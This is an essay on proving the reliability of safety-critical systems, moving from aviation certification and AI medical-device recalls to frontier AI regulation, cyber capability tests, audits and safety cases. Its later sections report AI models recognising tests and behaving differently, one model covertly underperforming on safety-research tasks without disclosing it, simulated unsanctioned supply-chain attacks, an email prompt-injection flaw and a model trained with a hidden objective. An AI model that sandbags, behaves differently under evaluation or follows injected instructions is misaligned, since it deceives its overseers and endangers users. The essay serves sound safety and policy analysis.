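The figure of one in a billion comes from past accident rates and a guess. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or once in a billion hours.

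The software objectives cover planning, requirements, code and testing. At level A, for example, developers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the code allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, one pair of tests must differ only in whether the wheels are on the ground, and another only in whether the lever has been pulled.

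Meeting all 71 objectives in DO-178C doesn't establish that the software will fail less than once in a billion hours, and the standard warns against converting its software levels into failure rates. The levels measure how carefully people developed the software. Failure probabilities like this one apply to hardware, whose parts wear out at rates engineers can measure.

### Downer's explanation

It is puzzling that airliners come close to one failure in a billion hours if nobody can test for a rate that low. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) offers an explanation. Downer is a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol who has studied how the FAA certifies aircraft.

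Officially, engineers test parts individually and then calculate their combined reliability, usually assuming they fail independently. That assumption may not hold for bird strikes, because a flock that hits one of an aircraft's engines may well hit the other.

More fundamentally, Downer argues that nobody can be sure a test resembles real use in every way that matters. To certify an engine, testers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, avoiding thawed birds because they have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire, and at what speed. These doubts are too small to matter for most purposes, but a claim of one failure in a billion hours leaves no room for even a slight error in the test.

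He concludes that regulators judge a new aircraft's reliability by looking at how earlier aircraft performed and checking that the new one differs only a little, rather than by predicting it from tests. Manufacturers have refined the same basic design for about 70 years, and fleets of nearly identical aircraft have flown enough hours to reveal rare faults. Airlines adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after decades of military use. Investigators also study each accident closely, and designers act on what they learn. For example, two Comet airliners broke up in 1954 because of fatigue cracks in the fuselage, a weakness that pressure tests had missed, and later designers changed the shape of the windows.

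Concorde is Downer's main evidence that this success depends on familiar designs. Its wings, materials, speed and altitude were all new to civil aviation. It had no fatal crash for 24 years and appeared very safe, but the small fleet made only about 50,000 flights in total, and one ended in a crash that killed everyone on board. At a rate of one fatal crash per million flights, the chance of at least one in 50,000 flights would have been about 5%. This suggests that Concorde was more dangerous than ordinary airliners, though one crash is too little data to estimate by how much.

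The historians of engineering Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant have replied that such doubts about tests matter little in practice. Engineers want things that work, and as Constant put it, "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for most technology, but he argues that extreme reliability is different because working "most of the time" falls far short of almost never failing.

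Another reply to Downer is that airliners have changed more than he allows. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers saw the move from metal to composite airframes as radical. Downer takes this as a sign of the industry's caution, since composites already had a long military record. His answer is reasonable for composites, but if people decide whether a change was small only after seeing how it turned out, the theory can explain any result. The 737 MAX was a modest update to a design from the 1960s, and it had two fatal crashes within five months.

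Downer's explanation still gives regulation considerable credit, but less for the official calculations than for the investigation of accidents, the sharing of lessons between airlines and the high cost of certifying anything new. The market also deserves some credit, because a reputation for crashes can ruin a manufacturer. Nobody can separate these influences, since every airliner goes through certification. The closest comparison is with military aircraft, whose designers accept more novelty. Downer describes these aircraft as orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners, but they also fly more dangerous missions.

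### Software that changes every few weeks

A robotaxi fleet can copy part of aviation's approach. It gains experience quickly, and its failure rate doesn't need to be as low as one in a billion hours to match human drivers, whose rate of fatal crashes is hundreds of times higher than that. Companies can also investigate every failure, as they have with those involving school buses and closed freeway lanes.

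Autonomous systems lack a stable design. Downer points out that the lessons of an accident are usually specific to one design, so many become irrelevant when the design changes. With conventional software, an engineer can often trace which functions a change affects and retest those, but retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour anywhere, including in situations that an earlier version had learned to handle.

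Developers can preserve some lessons from past failures by turning each failure into a test that every new version must pass. A regulator could require this and add failures from other companies, so that all robotaxi operators learned from one operator's mistake. Companies could also keep the most critical parts stable, for example by leaving an emergency braking monitor unchanged for years while they update the main driving software. These measures would slow the loss of what a company had learned, though they wouldn't make an old mileage record fully valid for new software.

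Aviation regulators are moving much more slowly on machine learning than road regulators. In a paper for a September conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explains that developers can't fully describe a learned system's behaviour by breaking down its requirements, as they do with ordinary software. It would therefore expect evidence about the training data, including how the developer selected and labelled them and whether they represent real operations. Developers would also have to show that the model can handle new and disturbed inputs, and monitor it in use for declining performance.

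EASA classifies AI by how much people remain involved. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 acts under a person's oversight, and level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover only levels 1 and 2 and exclude reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular fields of aviation. Level 3, the closest equivalent of a driverless car, appears only in draft guidance that EASA released for comment in June 2026, the month the UN forum approved its rules for driverless vehicles.

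In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It separates systems that finish learning before release from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. A system that has finished learning at least stays the same between approvals, so its service record applies to the version in use. The roadmap created no new route to approval, and developers still had to show that their systems met existing safety requirements.

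### Recalls of AI medical devices

Regulators of medical devices also rely on similarity to earlier products, but without aviation's long record of service. Most medical devices that use AI reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't require a trial on patients for this, and the earlier device may never have had one either.

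*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. About 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year.

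After adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, about 10% of comparable devices without it would have one.

This association doesn't show that requiring trials would prevent recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, so a company may have tested a device without the summary mentioning it. Careless companies may both skip trials and write worse software. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that monitors its product closely will find more faults to correct. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest this could reflect pressure to launch early, but it could also reflect having more customers to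 notice problems. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, and manufacturers recalled 43 of them. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Both this study and the previous one included too few recalled devices to measure the effect precisely.

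Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require trials on patients, or grant clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. The FDA could test whether such a requirement works by introducing it for some types of device a few years before others, choosing the order by lottery, and comparing how often devices in the two groups gave patients a wrong result.

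## General-purpose AI systems that act on their own

A robotaxi or an AI medical device has one job, so a regulator can ask how well it does that job. But the same AI agent may write software for one customer and pay invoices for another. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that has lasting goals, plans over several steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. Developers build these agents around general-purpose language models.

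### Why the usual evidence is hard to get

An agent has no operational design domain comparable to a robotaxi's streets and speeds. Anyone can send any text to an office agent that reads email. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, in which a crafted email could make the assistant expose private data without the user clicking anything. A company can limit the damage by restricting which tools and accounts an agent may use, but nobody can list all the situations it will meet.

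The specification is usually a sentence in ordinary language plus everything the user took for granted. An agent asked to free up storage could delete the only backup and still have followed the instruction literally. Engineers can prove narrow properties, for instance that the agent has no permission to delete backups. The "guaranteed safe" approach would need a model of everything the agent's actions could affect, which for an office agent includes other people's computers and decisions.

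Road safety researchers count injuries per mile. AI agents have no agreed equivalent measure, because a million email summaries and a million bank transfers carry very different amounts of risk. People also disagree about which outcomes to count as harm and how to weigh a leaked file against a wrong payment.

Developers release new models faster than evidence accumulates about old ones. Of the 18 models from three companies that Google researchers tested for a November 2026 paper, 16 had come out since late July. An agent can also change while its model stays the same, because its owner connects it to a new tool. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on how Chinese engineers translate "safety" and "security", summarises the view of the safety-case researchers Bloomfield and Rushby that engineers should assure a deployed system in a stated setting, not "safe AI" in the abstract. This fits the earlier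 experience with cars, but it creates a difficulty for lawmakers, because developers release general-purpose models before anyone knows all the settings in which people will use them.

The harms that worry lawmakers most are also too large and too rare to estimate by counting incidents. Suppose a government will accept no more than one chance in 1,000 per year that a model contributes to a catastrophe. By the zero-failure formula, it would take 3,000 years without such a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit.

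### Duties in Europe, California and New York

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring developers to document how they manage these risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American policy research centre CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish their own safety frameworks.

The EU AI Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, which the EU did not postpone when it postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Every provider must document its model and give information to companies that build on it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, and must reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

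A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, turns these short duties into procedures. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must examine four risks for their most capable models: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Before release, they send the Commission's AI Office a report, much like a safety case, that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

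California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and to report on each new frontier model. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, if a model contributed in certain ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers must also summarize the risks from models they use only internally and send these summaries to the state. The law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office to oversee developers.

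| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ training operations | 10²⁶ training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
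| Outside testing before release | Usually, under the Code | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | Not required |
| Who first decides how much risk is acceptable | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

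The most important decision SB 53 leaves to the developer is how much risk to accept. A state official can establish that a company published a framework and broke it, but can't use SB 53 to object that the framework tolerates too much risk. A company that promises little can therefore comply more easily than one that promises a lot, although false statements about catastrophic risk are illegal.

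European officials have more power. They can demand documents, test a model themselves or through independent experts, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Code requires outside testing, but a company can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looked for a qualified tester and couldn't find one.

### Three bills in Congress

No federal law yet sets safety duties for frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

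| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Whether to block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, and whether to block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |

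Only MONITOR makes approval a condition of every release, as type approval does for cars. SAFE AI, still a discussion draft, goes furthest in giving officials their own evidence. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before public release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. At the recent rate of releases, the three companies in Google's test would release about 70 models in that time.

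The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the first version, which would have required independent audits and incident reports and set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

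An agency can only block a dangerous model if it can recognise one in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another plan for checks before release, warned that such checks are only as strong as the federal testing centre's staff and tools. It added that with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. Supporters of private verifiers reply that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers could adapt their methods. But if developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers may compete to be lenient, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

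The White House has a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). It also does not fully define the "key areas" the new controls must monitor, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), so auditors may start work before the scope of their checks is settled.

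### Measuring a dangerous capability

Outsiders can already establish some facts about these models without taking the developer's word for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and tested whether AI models could break into it unaided. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had planted a way in, so the models had to find a route the testers didn't know about.

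According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

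The result shows that the underlying capability exists, which a regulator needs to know when deciding how good the safeguards have to be. It doesn't show how often a criminal using the public version would succeed against a real company, because the conditions favoured the models. AISI turned off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber security agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

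Progress had been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI network of 32 steps, and it did so in three of ten attempts, AISI reported. A second outside tester also found a sharp rise. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company gives success rates on tasks involving real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
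|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Two testers reached the same conclusion using different tasks, so it is less likely to result from the design of one test. But both models did better on the tasks labeled hard than on those labeled medium, so the labels are poor predictors of how well a model will do.

Turning such results into a legal or company threshold still takes judgement. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. "Many" and "hardened" have no exact meaning. While its first Astra model was still in development, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level and strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof. Acting before there is proof is sensible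 for a capability test, because waiting for certainty would mean releasing the model in the meantime.

### Right once and right every time

Users of an agent need to know how often it fails as well as what it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) measures this with questions most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

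The exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate two scores. The ordinary score is the chance that a model answers one question correctly on one try. The strict score is the chance that it answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, so one mistake in the 16 answers fails the group.

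GPT-6.2 Astra had an ordinary score of 97.8% and a strict score of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. The gap between the two models is 6.6 points on the ordinary score and 29.4 points on the strict score, so a buyer who saw only ordinary scores would badly underestimate the difference. The best five models averaged 85.8% on the strict score.

About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. When one of the top 12 models made any mistakes in a group of four questions, they were usually all on one question, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. Success on three versions of a question is therefore limited evidence that a model will answer the fourth correctly.

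The exam understates how reliable models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Individual people answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which matters little for an agent that works only with text. Opus 5.5 lost some points by refusing to answer, and its strict score would have been 67.4% if those refusals had counted as correct.

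The exam also tests only single answers, while an agent may take hundreds of steps. If each step had a 99% chance of being right and one mistake ruined the task, an agent would complete only 37% of 100-step tasks. Real agents often notice and correct mistakes, so this calculation overstates the problem. But Qi and colleagues point out that a small early error can lead to a serious action later. They therefore recommend measuring the agent's behavior during the task, such as how often it breaks a constraint, as well as whether it finishes.

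### Showing that harm will not happen

A single successful break-in is enough to prove that a model can break in, but harmless runs can't prove that it will never do harm, however many there are. Even a modest statistical claim about harm takes many more runs than one.

The Zero Energy figures show the difference. If 12 runs out of 12 succeed, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate under those conditions is at least 78%. If an agent in a different test has 12 opportunities to do something forbidden and does nothing wrong, the tester can be 95% confident only that it would misbehave less than 22% of the time. An agent that misbehaved in a fifth of its tasks would be useless and quite possibly dangerous.

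To show a rate below one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs without a failure. If each run cost as much as the quickest Zero Energy run, the test would cost $150 million. A rate of one in a million would still mean ten harmful acts a day for a company whose agents carry out ten million tasks daily. The runs would also have to resemble the tasks and conditions the agent meets in use, and nobody has a complete list of those.

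Failing to find a capability is also weak evidence that a system lacks it. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't solve Zero Energy, but another team might have improved its performance with better instructions or tools.

Testers can still find out whether a new model behaves worse than earlier ones. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because AISI chose the situations and nobody knows how often customers create similar ones.

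### When the model recognises a test

All these measurements depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its engines to behave differently in tests, but a language model can do so without anyone intending it, because it has learned what tests look like.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 conversations and task records drawn from both. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The models in this study are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from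 real use.

Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic found signs that it sometimes does. According to the company's 2025 safety report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of one set of test conversations. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model behaved worse in some cases.

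Suppose a model detects 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of all other situations, including real use. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests, or repeating them in other laboratories, would not correct the error.

A model's performance can also depend on how a task's purpose is described. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports giving GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks under two descriptions. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research, and about 16% when presented as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. GPT-6 Astra didn't disclose that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance.

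The lower score was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to get past monitoring, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right, so the finding doesn't show that the model was trying to undermine safety in general. Low scores are difficult for an assessor to interpret because the model may have been either unable or unwilling to do the work. Anyone who had seen only the safety version would have underestimated the model's performance by more than a third. OpenAI found that the gap grew during one stage of training but didn't find the exact cause.

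OpenAI's method is also a partial remedy, since a regulator could require it and an outsider could repeat it. The tester gives a model the same task under several descriptions and compares the scores. If the scores differ widely, none of them can be trusted on its own, while similar scores are reassuring only about the descriptions the tester tried.

Another approach is to adjust the model's internal activity. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to follow a harmless programming habit mainly when it detected signs of a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they could suppress the habit even when the test was obvious. The researchers had trained this behaviour into the model themselves, and it is harder to establish whether the method works as well on behaviour nobody has noticed. Companies can also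 compare test results with records of real use, which is the most direct check but is possible only after release.

### Safety cases for frontier models

No single test can settle whether a model is safe, so a developer needs a safety case. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four types: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent one, the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or other, credible AI systems have judged it safe.

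The first argument, that the model is incapable of causing the harm, is the easiest to support, because a model that can't break into a weakly defended network is unlikely to bring down a power grid. But the argument stops working as models improve. After Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly base a cyber safety case for GPT-6.2 Astra on it. OpenAI would have to argue that its safeguards stop criminals from using the capability and that the model won't use it unprompted.

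Those two claims need different evidence. Outside experts can attack the safeguards and measure how long it takes to get through, but if they fail, they may only have lacked the skill. The claim that the model won't misuse its abilities depends on tests of behaviour, so it is the most vulnerable to a model that recognises tests. The fourth argument relies on AI systems to give the verdict, so the same problem applies to them.

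Anthropic published an early example in October 2025, a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. The company considered evidence about the model's abilities, its behaviour and the company's own monitoring, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with access to unpublished information. It agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Two similar verdicts reached through different reasoning are more informative than the company's verdict alone. But the report appeared five months after the model's release, when Anthropic had already released newer models.

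### Grading the audits

How much a reader should trust such a review depends on what the reviewer could see. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. They define an audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and accept some of the company's statements without checking them. At the highest, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The upper two levels need methods that don't exist yet.

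The levels measure how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is. A company with terrible practices could receive a high level because its audit was thorough. The public could easily misread that level as a safety rating, so a law that used the scale should require companies to publish the audit's findings beside the level.

In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups raised a more basic objection to voluntary audits, writing to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), asks for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards. Audits need outside standards because without them, an auditor can confirm that a company keeps its promises but has little basis for saying that the promises are too weak.

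One defense of the graded scale is that governments don't yet know enough to write good standards, and audits would show them what companies do. That is a fair reason to start now with the lower levels, but it does less to justify leaving audits voluntary, since the least careful developers would probably opt out.

Companies also worry that deep access could leak trade secrets or the models themselves. Auditors could work on the company's premises, as the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would, to keep sensitive material on site. But a regulator would have to rotate the auditors to keep them independent.

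*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Anthropic experiment on whether auditors' level of access affects what they find. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. Four teams and one hidden objective are too few to show how often auditors succeed, but a regulator could repeat the exercise with many models and use the results to decide how much access each level of audit should require.
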